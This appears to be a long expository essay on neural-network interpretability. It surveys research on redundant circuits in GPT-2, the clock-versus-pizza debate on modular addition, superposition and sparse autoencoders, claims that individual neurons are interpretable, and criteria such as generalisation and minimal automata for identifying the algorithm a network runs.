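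Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from handwritten 1s, to see whether the problem disappears with size. The network had two layers of 128 neurons followed by some very small layers. They could search only the small layers, where they found 3,209 working circuits. If the rest of the network contains at least one working circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209. Telling 0s from 1s is still a simple task, and nobody can exhaustively search a language model.

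### Nearly separate circuits in GPT-2

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2, an early language model, for a circuit that could do the task with all connections outside it set to zero. They then searched for another such circuit, with a penalty for reusing the first one's connections.

In indirect object identification, a network must name the recipient, such as Juana when Kristi gives something to her. Two different circuits both chose the right name every time. One used 1,158 of the network's roughly 32,500 connections and the other used 1,289, but they shared only 96. Across the circuits found in twenty searches, 7,382 connections appeared in at least one circuit and 11 appeared in all of them.

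Chen and colleagues conclude that the model has many distinct mechanisms for the task, all active in normal use. They distinguish this from the backup attention heads that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 in 2022, which are mostly inactive until someone removes the heads that normally do the job. Backup heads are a clear case of redundancy. The 2025 position paper *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses "overdetermination" for any network with several independently sufficient causal pathways, and recommends more targeted interventions to tell these pathways apart.

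I think the small overlap between the two circuits makes the evidence for many separate mechanisms look stronger than it is. When Chen and colleagues removed the first circuit and kept everything else, the model chose the right name only 46% of the time, which is no better than guessing. Yet 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections were still in place. I would expect an independent mechanism to keep working. Either the 96 connections the circuits share matter a great deal, or the other connections interfere.

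A few shared connections seem to matter. Using only the 11 connections common to all twenty circuits gave more than 90% accuracy, and using just three of them gave 86.7%. When Chen and colleagues excluded those three from their search, they found no good circuit for the whole task. The twenty circuits look more like a small common core with many possible additions than like unrelated mechanisms.

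Chen and colleagues reply that none of the core's three connections is essential on its own. Removing any one of them from the full model leaves its accuracy at 99.8% or higher, although removing any two reduces it to about 31%. They also split the task by the order of the names in the prompt, and found good circuits for each half that avoided all three connections. So the core may be necessary only for a circuit that handles both orders.

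The results also depend on how much the circuit has to reproduce. Using another search method, Chen and colleagues compared circuits that only had to favor the right name with circuits that had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next word. Under the looser requirement, the least similar pair shared 6% of the connections used by either circuit. Under the stricter one, the least similar pair shared 34%. The stricter requirement removed some of the variety but didn't produce a single circuit.

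They also give a theoretical reason to expect many circuits. If a model's answer depends on a sum of small contributions from thousands of connections, many different subsets will add up to nearly the same total. The small differences won't change the answer as long as the right name scores well above the others. But this argument doesn't imply that the model uses each subset as a mechanism. Some subsets may just add up to the right answer when a search has set all the other connections to zero.

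### Every subset of twelve neurons

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested groups of neurons small enough to search completely. Yavuz started from a demonstration by the AI company Goodfire, in which a language model answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar", but answered "Simba" after researchers removed 18 neurons. This shows that the group matters, but not whether all 18 neurons do, or whether removing others would have had the same effect.

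Yavuz used smaller pre-trained models and groups of twelve neurons. Each group has 4,096 subsets, counting the empty one, so Yavuz could test them all.

In one experiment, a model with 600 million parameters chose the capital of a country from two options. Setting a selected group of neurons to zero reduced the gap between the right answer's score and the wrong one's by 27%, while doing the same to random neurons had almost no effect. The result also held for rephrased and new questions, so the group passed the usual checks. But replacing the neurons' values with their values from other capital questions changed nothing, because those values were nearly constant. The model depended on the neurons being on, but there was no sign that they carried information about particular capitals, and the usual checks were too weak to show this.

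The main experiment used two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" A model has to get from the film to Simba and then to Scar. For each question, Yavuz chose twelve neurons and replaced their values with their values on the simpler question of who the main character is. In three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, this made the model prefer the intermediate answer, such as "Simba", on 28 of 32 questions, while replacing the values of random neurons never did.

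The models rarely needed the whole group for this. On the *Lion King* question, the smallest sufficient subset had four neurons in one model, seven in another and eight in the third. On some other questions, one neuron was enough. Seventeen of the 28 questions had two sufficient subsets with no neurons in common.

Such alternatives seemed more likely to exist when the model was less confident. They existed for 13 of the 15 questions where the original margin was below 4, but for only 4 of the 13 where it was 4 or more. For the other nine, any two sufficient subsets shared at least one neuron.

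A less confident model can have more separate groups of neurons that change the answer without having more mechanisms. Suppose each of the twelve neurons reduces the margin by 1. If the margin is 3.5, any four neurons will change the answer, so we can find three separate groups that do it. If the margin is 7.5, we need eight neurons, and any two groups of eight must share at least four. The neurons do the same thing in both cases, and only the margin differs. The real effects were roughly additive. Summing the effects of single neurons predicted the effects of groups with R² between 0.84 and 0.90, although groups had somewhat less effect than the sum.

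The alternatives Yavuz found seem to be different ways of picking enough neurons from a larger group that contributes to the same computation. I'd count most of this as redescription, though one could also call it mild redundancy. Many subsets are sufficient, but there is roughly one answer to how much each neuron contributes.

The study is small, and Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after looking at some of the data. The subsets come from only twelve selected neurons, so a confident model could have alternatives elsewhere. Copying in values from an unrelated two-step question also lowered the margin substantially, so part of the effect came from disrupting the right answer rather than from supplying the intermediate one.

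### The clock and the pizza

Researchers have tried to tell apart two algorithms that small networks might use for modular addition, where numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. With twelve hours, 5 + 9 = 2. Networks that learn this task place each number on a circle, and the two proposed algorithms differ in how the network then adds them.

In the "clock" algorithm, the network adds angles. On a twelve-hour face, 5 is at 150 degrees and 9 is at 270. The angles add up to 420 degrees, which is one full turn plus 60 degrees, the position of 2. In the "pizza" algorithm, the network averages the two points instead. The midpoint between 5 and 9 lies in the direction of 210 degrees, and doubling that angle also gives 420.

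If the two numbers are at angles α and β, the algorithms produce these points:

Clock: (cos(α + β), sin(α + β))

Pizza: ½(cos α + cos β, sin α + sin β) = cos((α − β)/2) × (cos((α + β)/2), sin((α + β)/2))

The factor cos((α − β)/2) makes the pizza's result weaker when the numbers are far apart on the circle. It is 0.5 for 5 and 9, and zero for 3 and 9, which are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the circle and has no direction. Networks can reduce this problem by using several circles with the numbers in different orders.

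The two algorithms therefore imply different internal values for the network, even though they give the same answers. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu et al., 2023) uses two measures to tell them apart. "Gradient symmetricity" compares how the output responds to small changes in the two inputs. If a network only adds two points, moving either point has the same effect. Adding angles requires multiplication, so the effect of moving one point depends on where the other is. "Distance irrelevance" measures how little the output depends on the distance between the two numbers.

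Zhong and colleagues concluded that networks with ordinary, trainable attention learned the clock algorithm, while those whose attention was fixed to treat all positions equally learned the pizza algorithm. They also found networks that seemed to contain both. If they were right, these networks have definite algorithms that researchers can distinguish by experiment, and some have redundant mechanisms.

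Two 2025 papers by overlapping teams disagree with this conclusion in different ways. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) argues that the clock and the pizza are both versions of one more abstract algorithm. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, if a whole number from 0 to 90 leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. In the networks, each group of neurons responds to an approximate set of possible answers, and the network outputs the answer that best fits all the sets.

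McCracken and colleagues compare this to a standard method of searching a graph, which programmers can implement with different data structures. On this view, clock and pizza are two implementations of the same method, so each could correctly describe a different network. The disagreement is partly about how much detail an algorithm should include.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, make a stronger claim, that the networks labelled "clock" aren't clocks at all. They start from the observation that a first-layer neuron's value, before rectification, is close to a wave in one number plus a wave in the other:

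cos(α + φ) + cos(β + ψ)

Here φ and ψ are shifts that the neuron learns. If the two shifts are equal, this becomes

cos φ (cos α + cos β) − sin φ (sin α + sin β)

which is a weighted sum of the pizza's two coordinates. If the two shifts within each neuron aren't matched to each other, the layer keeps the two numbers' positions separate, in a doughnut shape called a torus. Neither case gives the clock, because cos(α + β) isn't a sum of one part that depends on α and another that depends on β.

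They then looked at trained networks, including a clock network and a pizza network published by Zhong and colleagues. In both, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation within a group of first-layer neurons, and the points formed the pizza's disc. The neurons in both also responded most strongly when the two numbers were close together, which was supposed to be characteristic of the pizza. Across hundreds more networks, the distribution of where each neuron responds most strongly was very similar for the two kinds of attention. Networks that received the two numbers side by side, without adding or mixing them first, formed the torus instead.

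This is fairly strong evidence against the original distinction, because it concerns the activations themselves and not just how to label them. However, it relies on the wave formula, which is an approximation, and the differences between the two kinds of attention were small but statistically significant. It also covers only small networks trained on modular addition, so it doesn't refute the claim that language models add with a clock. But it gives a reason to check whether language models' activations depend on the distance between the two numbers.

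Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues still describe the disc and the torus as one algorithm, because a simple linear projection turns the torus into the disc. Someone interested in whether a network keeps the two numbers separate would count them as two algorithms. We can tell from the activations which shape a network has, but not whether a different shape makes it a different algorithm.

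## Does a network come with its own units?

Every algorithm has variables, such as a "same or different" result or an angle on a clock face. To test whether a network runs the algorithm, researchers have to decide which parts of its activations count as those variables, which may be single neurons, rotated directions, or larger regions of activation space. If researchers have to supply these units themselves, two of them can choose different units and each find an algorithm in the same network. There is much less room for such competing interpretations if the network's own properties determine one set of units.

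### Axes that the architecture picks out

A layer's activations are a list of numbers, which we can treat as a point in a space with one axis per neuron. We can describe the same point with any other set of axes. A privileged basis is a set of axes that the architecture treats differently from other directions.

Rectification, which replaces negative values with zero, gives neurons a special status among possible units. Suppose two neurons have the values 3 and −4. Rectifying them gives 3 and 0. If we first rotate the space by 90 degrees, the values become 4 and 3. Rectification doesn't change these, so rotating back gives 3 and −4 again. The result therefore depends on the axes, and the network always uses the neurons' own axes. The same is true of most functions that a network applies to each unit separately. Weighted sums don't depend on the axes, because rotating the activations and the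 weights together gives the same sum.

This doesn't guarantee that single neurons have functions people can recognise. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a study of ResNet50, an image classifier, by Dreyer and colleagues. One neuron responded to lipstick and wild boars, and another to clock faces, combination locks and tall ground-walking birds. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The paper argues that non-linear functions make a network only somewhat more likely to concentrate meaning in single neurons.

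Every layer of a transformer reads from the residual stream and adds to it. In many models, we can rotate this stream without changing any output, so it largely lacks a privileged basis. A direction that combines several of the stream's numbers could therefore play the same role as the first number alone.

But each layer also contains a block of neurons, called an MLP, that does apply a non-linear function to each unit. Shone and Dunlap (2026) explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that an MLP neuron reads from the stream, multiplies one fixed vector by its activation, and adds the result back to the stream. The neurons therefore pick out directions in the stream even though the stream's own axes don't matter. However, a typical layer has several times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so these directions can't all be independent.

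Different parts of a transformer may need different units. Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, expects researchers to need one kind of tool for the residual stream and another for attention, according to Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*. He regards MLPs as fairly sparse and tractable already. Some units may also span more than one direction. In Goodfire's work on vision models, a "rabbit" feature takes up a few dimensions, with ears in one place and faces in another.

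### More features than neurons

The best-known explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving the features slightly overlapping directions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) built small networks in which they could study this fully.

For example, two neurons can store three features, A, B and C, as directions 120 degrees apart. A later unit reads a feature by measuring how far the activations extend along that feature's direction and setting any negative result to zero.

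| Active features | Readings for A, B, C | After rectification |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, rectification removes all the interference. When two are active, the readings are weaker but still identify the right features. When all three are active, their directions cancel out and the information is lost. The scheme therefore works only if the features rarely occur together.

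If A points along the first neuron's axis, that neuron's value is 1 when A is active and −0.5 when B or C is. It responds to all three features, even if they have nothing in common. The three directions would work just as well if they were rotated together by 10 degrees, so we could learn very little about what the network represents from the values of a single neuron.

But polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition. In the "and" network described earlier, both neurons mix the two inputs, even though the network has two dimensions for its two features. The weights have rotated the features away from the neurons' axes. The Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives this as one of three alternative explanations. The other two are that the network represents features non-linearly, or that it composes its representations without separate features. Barez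 and colleagues also stress that superposition in language models is still a hypothesis.

### What sparse autoencoders find

If the network's units are overlapping directions, researchers need a way to find them. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. It approximates a layer's activations, a, as f<sub>1</sub>d<sub>1</sub> + f<sub>2</sub>d<sub>2</sub> + ..., where each d is a direction of length 1 and most of the strengths, f, are zero. A common training objective is to minimise:

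‖a − (f<sub>1</sub>d<sub>1</sub> + f<sub>2</sub>d<sub>2</sub> + ...)‖² + λ(|f<sub>1</sub>| + |f<sub>2</sub>| + ...)

The first part is the approximation error. The second is a penalty for using many directions, and the researcher sets its weight, λ.

The method often finds directions that are easier to describe than neurons. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied it to an image classifier in which researchers had already found neurons that detect curves. The method found more curve detectors that filled gaps in the known set, and it split some polysemantic neurons into simpler features.

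However, the objective doesn't measure how the network uses a direction. Suppose a network stores three colours and three shapes along six perpendicular directions, and every object activates one colour and one shape with strength 1. A dictionary of those six directions reproduces any object with two entries, at a total strength of 2. A dictionary of nine combinations, such as "red square" and "blue circle", needs one entry per object, at a strength of √2, or about 1.41. Both dictionaries reproduce every object exactly, so the penalty favours the nine combinations, even if every later layer reads colour and shape separately.

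*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask et al., 2025) reports something similar in real dictionaries. Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder on the directions in a first one's dictionary, and found that an "Einstein" direction was roughly the sum of directions for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They also compared dictionaries of different sizes. The larger ones contained some information that the smaller ones lacked, along with finer versions of features the smaller ones already had. So a small dictionary may be incomplete, and the entries in a larger one may still not be basic units.

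One response is the "Matryoshka" sparse autoencoder, which Bussmann and colleagues proposed in 2025. It trains dictionaries of several sizes together, each nested inside the next, and requires the smaller ones to reproduce the activations on their own. This helps preserve general features such as "red" when the dictionary also has room for "red square". But the researcher still chooses the sizes, and the method doesn't identify which level of nesting the network uses.

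Even when the dictionary size is fixed, the features a sparse autoencoder learns can depend on chance. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. With dictionaries of about 131,000 entries for one MLP in Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared. They concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to break up activation space, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

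Song and colleagues improved on this in 2025, reporting that suitable design choices can bring the average similarity between matched entries in two dictionaries to 0.80, where 1 means identical. This doesn't contradict the 30% figure, which is the share of features that matched closely. Stability also isn't enough, because every run in the example with colours and shapes might settle on the same nine combinations, which would still be the wrong units for explaining what the later layers do.

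A dictionary can also look meaningful when the network has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights, and the resulting features received automated interpretability scores similar to those for trained models. These scores measure how well a written description of a feature predicts when it will be active. Perhaps the structure was already in the text, and the random layers preserved much of it. Some features of trained models do clearly reflect learned computation, but we can't identify them from an average score.

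Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Position* that training a sparse autoencoder shows that one sparse set of directions reproduces the activations well, but not that it is the only such set. They add that a description that predicts when a feature is active doesn't show that the feature has any causal role.

Sparse shift autoencoders learn from pairs of examples that differ in a few concepts. Under the method's assumptions, they are guaranteed to recover the concepts that vary, up to the order and scale of the directions. But if sentiment and topic always change together in the pairs, the method can't separate them. The guarantee concerns the concepts that vary in the data, so it would take further work to show that the network computes with those concepts.

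### The cat-and-car neuron

Dictionaries seemed necessary because individual neurons seemed impossible to interpret. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, helped spread that view by co-authoring a 2020 paper that presented a neuron in InceptionV1 as a clear example of arbitrary mixing, because it responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that he and much of the field had misread this evidence.

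He now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that it also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes move its value in the opposite direction. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the neuron responds to pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

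"V shape" is a better explanation than "cats and cars" because it covers images that the old description didn't, but it may still be incomplete. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* says that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron does detect cats and cars, which share the V shape. If the neuron responds more strongly to a cat's face than to an equally pointed piece of paper, "V shape" leaves out part of what it does.

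Cammarata blames other apparent mixtures on poor tools and poor architecture. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. He found that 99–100% of them were after architectural changes that engineers had introduced to help deep layers learn, with the same model size and training data. The original last layer is still hard to interpret, but if this result holds up, how closely features line up with neurons depends a lot on the network's design.

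He explains most of the remaining mixtures by "recursive generalisation", in which a neuron that detects one thing comes to detect related things as well during training. For example, one neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy" and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

### One main job

Cammarata also did a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model. He estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, and that about 7% have two related jobs. He doesn't yet understand the other 2–4%.

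A pole is one end of a neuron's activation range. Neurons in this kind of model multiply two numbers, so their activations can be strongly positive or strongly negative. A neuron that responded to legal terms at one end and recipes at the other would count as two poles with one job each. If a neuron's two poles were independent, a 90% rate would mean that about 81% of neurons had one main job at each end, and those two jobs could be unrelated.

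In 2023, Cammarata, then at OpenAI, could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. The 90% figure is for a different model and counts poles rather than neurons. Press coverage often compared the two figures, but Zvi Mowshowitz warns on his blog, thezvi, that they aren't like-for-like. A more recent check of GPT-2 XL offers the closest comparison. In it, Cammarata judged that about 70% of 500 randomly chosen neurons had one main meaning. A sample of that size is usually accurate to within about four percentage points, so chance can't explain the rise from 1.7%. Better tools might explain it, but so might a looser standard.

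According to IBTimes UK, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but said that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic to him.

Each step in the "iy" neuron's history makes sense, but "iy" and "do it yourself" share no property that would explain why the neuron responds to both. If a chain of associations is enough to make these responses one job, almost any set of responses could count as one, given a long enough chain. The V shape is a stronger case for one job because researchers can look for that single property in new images.

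*NeuronScope* (2026) divides a neuron's responses more finely, breaking them into simple conditions and grouping similar ones, so one neuron may have separate clusters for expressing causes and for using prepositions. Cammarata might describe the same neuron as having a main function and an offshoot. The two descriptions could match on every input that activates the neuron and still differ on how many functions it has.

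Cammarata writes that "Polysemanticity is often more a claim about the observer than the neuron." He means that people often call a neuron polysemantic when they haven't yet found a good explanation. His example is a neuron that responded to "pr", encoded web addresses and some Bengali text. The addresses, once decoded, turned out to contain "pr" words. The point also applies to claims that a neuron has a single meaning, because an observer has to decide which responses are similar enough to count as one meaning.

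### What a neuron adds to the model

Another way to count a neuron's jobs is to look at its effect on the rest of the network. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that contributes the name "John" to the output for two inputs with little in common. One is a question about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and the other is about the author of the fourth Gospel.

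Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. This suggests that the residual stream has a fairly stable set of meaningful directions, even if its axes aren't privileged.

Their result doesn't confirm the 90% figure, because it measures something different. An MLP neuron can only add multiples of one vector, so a neuron with several kinds of input will always seem more unified when we look at its output than at its inputs. The phrase "at once" also leaves open whether later layers use the same contribution differently on different occasions.

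In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) look at this larger context by identifying the small circuits a neuron takes part in and grouping them into "modes". They conclude that neurons are sparse, predictable units of computation that can be described concisely. One example is a neuron for "Colorado" with a rare "Tornado" mode. The two words are spelled alike but mean very different things, so the neuron could be counted as doing one job or two.

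### Labels and computation

Being able to label a network's units doesn't show that the network computes in those units. In the small network that matches pairs, for example, every neuron in the first layer has an exact label, such as "x1 is larger than x2", so an audit would find that each one has a single meaning.

But none of these neurons is a variable of the three-step algorithm, because the second layer uses only the sum for each pair. So even if we labeled every neuron perfectly, we would still have to work out which groups of neurons correspond to the algorithm's variables.

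In one sense, a network's computation is always carried out in neurons, because the non-linear function acts on each neuron separately, whether or not anyone can say what the neuron means. The architecture fixes this privileged basis, and a sparse autoencoder can't change it. But we can't work out from this basis alone how to shorten the network's arithmetic into an algorithm.

Nanda has a similar worry about combinations. Hindustan Times reports that he thinks researchers may understand some of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they understand all of it. For example, a neuron that detects pointed objects might contribute to a dangerous plan when active alongside a neuron for socks. Researchers couldn't learn this from the two neurons' labels and would have to study what later layers do when both are active.

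Practical tests also suggest that single neurons are useful but not always the best units. In Shone and Dunlap's experiments, neurons chosen without labelled training examples changed a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. They were usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text, though better than keyword searches, possibly because the relevant information is spread over several neurons, which a classifier can combine.

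Facts seem to be spread across many neurons in this way. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. Someone could therefore label each neuron correctly and still have to choose whether to treat them as many small variables or as one.

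## What would single out one computation?

A perfect interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) doesn't show which algorithm a network runs, and neither does a good label for every neuron. One remedy is to make the test stricter, by limiting the alignment map or by requiring predictions that a contrived map would get wrong. Another is to look for a description of the computation that is unique for mathematical reasons.

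### Limits on the map

Sutter and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply if we allow only linear alignment maps, but this rule doesn't exclude parasite features. The rule also needs an independent justification. If our only reason for adopting it were that it led to the algorithm we expected, we would be choosing the answer ourselves.

The best justification for allowing only linear maps is still that later layers read activations through weighted sums. Geiger and colleagues add that nobody has yet found a variable that a pre-trained language model uses but stores non-linearly. But most searches have used only linear maps, which weakens this evidence. Sutter and colleagues point out that networks compute non-linear functions, so we have no prior reason to expect them to store everything linearly.

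A linear map can also fail because the researcher picked the wrong variable. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a GPT model on the board game Othello, and needed a non-linear probe to read the colour of each piece from its activations. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that the model represented each piece as belonging to the player to move or to the opponent, which a linear probe could recover. A piece's colour depends on both whose piece it is and whose turn it is, and no weighted sum of the two gives the colour.

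We could penalize complicated maps rather than ban them. The contrived map for the tiny "and" network needs two activations for each of its twelve mixed pairs, or 24 numbers, while the rotation needs one angle. With 100 inputs there would be 9,900 mixed pairs, but still one angle. We would then choose the algorithm and map with the shortest combined description, after adding a penalty for each intervention they get wrong. Geiger and colleagues cite evidence that people and neural networks both learn in ways that favour short descriptions, which is some reason to expect a trained network to have a compact algorithm.

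There is no agreed way to weigh simplicity against accuracy. In the earlier pair-matching experiments, using eight coordinates for each result instead of one raised the IIA by 12 percentage points. Whether that gain justifies seven more coordinates depends on how heavily we penalize each extra one. The length of a description also depends on the language we write it in, since a language with a built-in command for the contrived map would make that map's description short.

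Comparing trained networks with untrained ones doesn't require a penalty for complex maps. Sutter and colleagues' most flexible map scored over 80% on random weights, so even a perfect score on the trained network would be less than 20 points better. If a rotation scores about 50% on random weights and 100% after training, that is much stronger evidence that training produced the structure.

Parasite features could pass this comparison, because the two directions they link may exist only in trained networks. A deliberately false algorithm is a better control for them. The experiment that made a carry add 7 as easily as 10 used such a control. Researchers could routinely test several false algorithms and report their scores alongside that of the algorithm they propose. This would expose many parasites, although nobody can try every false algorithm.

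### Predictions about new inputs

Geiger and colleagues put more weight on generalisation. They imagine a child who can judge whether two shapes match in the same way as two faces, and can also tell an up arrow from a down arrow. If the child runs the three-step algorithm, they should be able to make the same judgement about shapes and arrows without further practice. If they fail, the internal state we took to represent "same" represented at most "same expression".

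*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tests a version of this idea on Llama 3 8B. It tries to predict whether the model will answer a prompt correctly after a change to something irrelevant to the task, such as the currency or the language of the names.

Huang and colleagues' best method starts from an algorithm that earlier researchers had proposed and uses distributed alignment search to locate its variables. In indirect object identification, for example, they located the variable for the giver's position. To judge a new prompt, they copied the variable's value from that prompt into several old prompts that the model had answered correctly. If the new prompt names the giver second, the model should now complete each old prompt with the first name in it. The more often it does, the more likely it should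 be that its answer to the new prompt is right.

They compared this with two methods that don't require knowing an algorithm. One uses the probability the model assigns to its own answer, and the other trains a probe on the activations at the last token of the prompt. The scores below are the chance that a randomly chosen right answer ranks above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

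| Method | Price task, usual prompts | Dollar sign changed to lira | Names task, usual prompts | Names from another language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's confidence | 0.793 | 0.631 | 0.935 | 0.767 |
| Probe at the last token | 0.955 | 0.627 | 0.822 | 0.607 |
| Copying the algorithm's variables | 0.907 | 0.856 | 0.999 | 0.997 |

The probe was the best of the three on ordinary price questions but nearly useless once the currency changed. Across five tasks with two changes each, copying the variables did best in eight of the ten cases and improved the average score by 13.84% over earlier methods. Copying helped less on multiple-choice questions from many school and university subjects. Huang and colleagues think this is because the questions share little except their format, so the known algorithm is very incomplete.

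They also found that a high IIA doesn't guarantee good predictions. Prediction scores generally rose with IIA, but this trend didn't hold when IIA was close to 100%. Some activations in early layers had strong causal effects but predicted correctness poorly, probably because the model computes them equally well whether or not it goes on to answer correctly. Huang and colleagues suggest that when two candidate locations for a variable have a similar IIA, we should prefer the one that predicts behaviour better.

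This is good evidence that variables found by intervention hold up better on new inputs than features found by correlation. It's less direct evidence that prediction can single out an algorithm, because Huang and colleagues used one accepted algorithm for each task, didn't test rivals, and used only rotations. Generalising to new words also isn't always enough, since the parasite feature that linked a sentence's topic to its sentiment generalised to new words too.

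Two algorithms with the same input-output function give the same answers on every new input, but a network's mistakes can sometimes show which one it is using. The damaged pair-matching network is wrong only on the four inputs that end in 0, 1, whereas a network that keeps a running count and misses a 1 in the last position would be wrong on all eight inputs that end in 1. If a network never makes a mistake, only the interventions can help us distinguish the two algorithms.

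Someone also has to decide how far the inputs should differ from those already observed. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras, 2026) makes this choice explicit. A standard abstraction has to hold under one set of background conditions, and the strictest kind has to hold under all of them, which is impossible to learn from data. The paper instead requires the abstraction to hold for every distribution of conditions within a chosen distance of the observed one, and looks for the map with the smallest worst-case error in that range. Its method uses linear maps between causal models with additive noise, so it isn't yet a test for language models. Choosing the distance is also partly a judgement about which changes matter, though the paper derives bounds that help to set it from the amount of data.

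### What the network can learn next

Geiger and colleagues suggest that a good explanation should also help us predict what a network will do after further training. For example, suppose we want the small pair-matching network to compute something new, whether both pairs match. The last two units in its second layer already hold a and b, which measure how much each pair differs, so we only have to change the output weights from 1, 1, −0.99 and −0.99 to 0, 0, 1 and 1. The output is then a + b, which is zero, meaning "yes", exactly when both pairs match.

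A network that kept only a running count couldn't learn the new task this way. By the end it would have overwritten its earlier counts, and the final count is even both for 0, 0, 1, 1, where the digits within each pair match, and for 0, 1, 0, 1, where they differ. The two algorithms give the same answers to the original question but lead to different predictions about retraining.

Training history could provide similar evidence. Geiger and colleagues cite work by Nanda and others in which memorised answers gradually gave way to a general method as a network began to generalise. It counts in a variable's favour if it appears at the same time as the ability it is supposed to explain. By this standard, Sutter and colleagues' rotations did better than their flexible maps.

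But timing is only a correlation, and Geiger and colleagues argue for the learning criterion without testing it. A fair test would use rival algorithms to predict, before any further training, how quickly a network will learn new tasks. The result would also depend on the training method. Two networks that run the same algorithm may learn at different speeds because rescaling the weights can alter the gradients.

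Another drawback of using history as the criterion is that the damaged pair-matching network and its identical twin, which learned the rival task from the start, would compute different things. Predictions about further training don't raise this problem, because the same training would change both networks in the same way.

### The smallest machine for odd and even

Some computational problems have a single smallest machine that solves them. For example, to decide whether a string of any length has an odd number of 1s, a machine only needs to track whether the count so far is odd or even. It can treat 11 and 1010 alike because both have an even number of 1s, and adding the same ending to each will always give the same answer. It must distinguish 11 from 1 because their answers already differ.

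Two beginnings of an input belong to the same group if every possible continuation leads to the same answer for both. John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in the late 1950s that the smallest finite-state automaton for a task has one state for each group. Any other automaton of that size for the same task differs from it only in the names of its states. Telling whether the number of 1s is odd or even requires two groups, so the automaton has two states. It stays in the same state on a 0 and switches on a 1.

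A network may nevertheless run a larger machine. For example, it could count the 1s modulo 4, cycling through states 0, 1, 2 and 3, and answer "odd" in states 1 and 3.

| Input so far | Smallest automaton | Counting in fours |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | even | 0 |
| 1 | odd | 1 |
| 1, 1 | even | 2 |
| 1, 1, 0 | even | 2 |
| 1, 1, 0, 1 | odd | 3 |

If we merge state 0 with 2 and state 1 with 3, the four-state automaton becomes the two-state one, and every intervention on the merged states has the right effect. So the two-state automaton is a true description of the network that counts in fours, but it omits the differences between the states we merged. Changing state 2 to state 0 would never change an answer, but the network would go through different states afterwards.

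The smallest automaton can also be the wrong description. We derive it from the correct answers without looking at any network, so it can't show how a particular network gets them. For example, the small pair-matching network answers the odd-or-even question for four digits without keeping a running count. A larger network could work the same way on eight digits, combining them in pairs, then combining the results in pairs until one is left.

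Uniqueness also depends on the kind of machine we allow. Méloux and colleagues found several formulas for exclusive OR that used different gates, and no single one was best. A canonical form therefore removes arbitrary choices within one way of describing a computation, but we still have to justify describing the network that way.

### Minimal machines for prediction

Language models predict what comes next instead of answering yes or no. Computational mechanics, a theory from the study of chaotic systems, extends the idea of a smallest machine to prediction. It groups two beginnings of a sequence together if they give the same probabilities for everything that could follow. These groups are called causal states, and the machine that moves between them is the process's ε-machine. According to *Beliefs in feedback* (2026), researchers in several fields, including reinforcement learning, independently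 arrived at the same minimal summary of the past.

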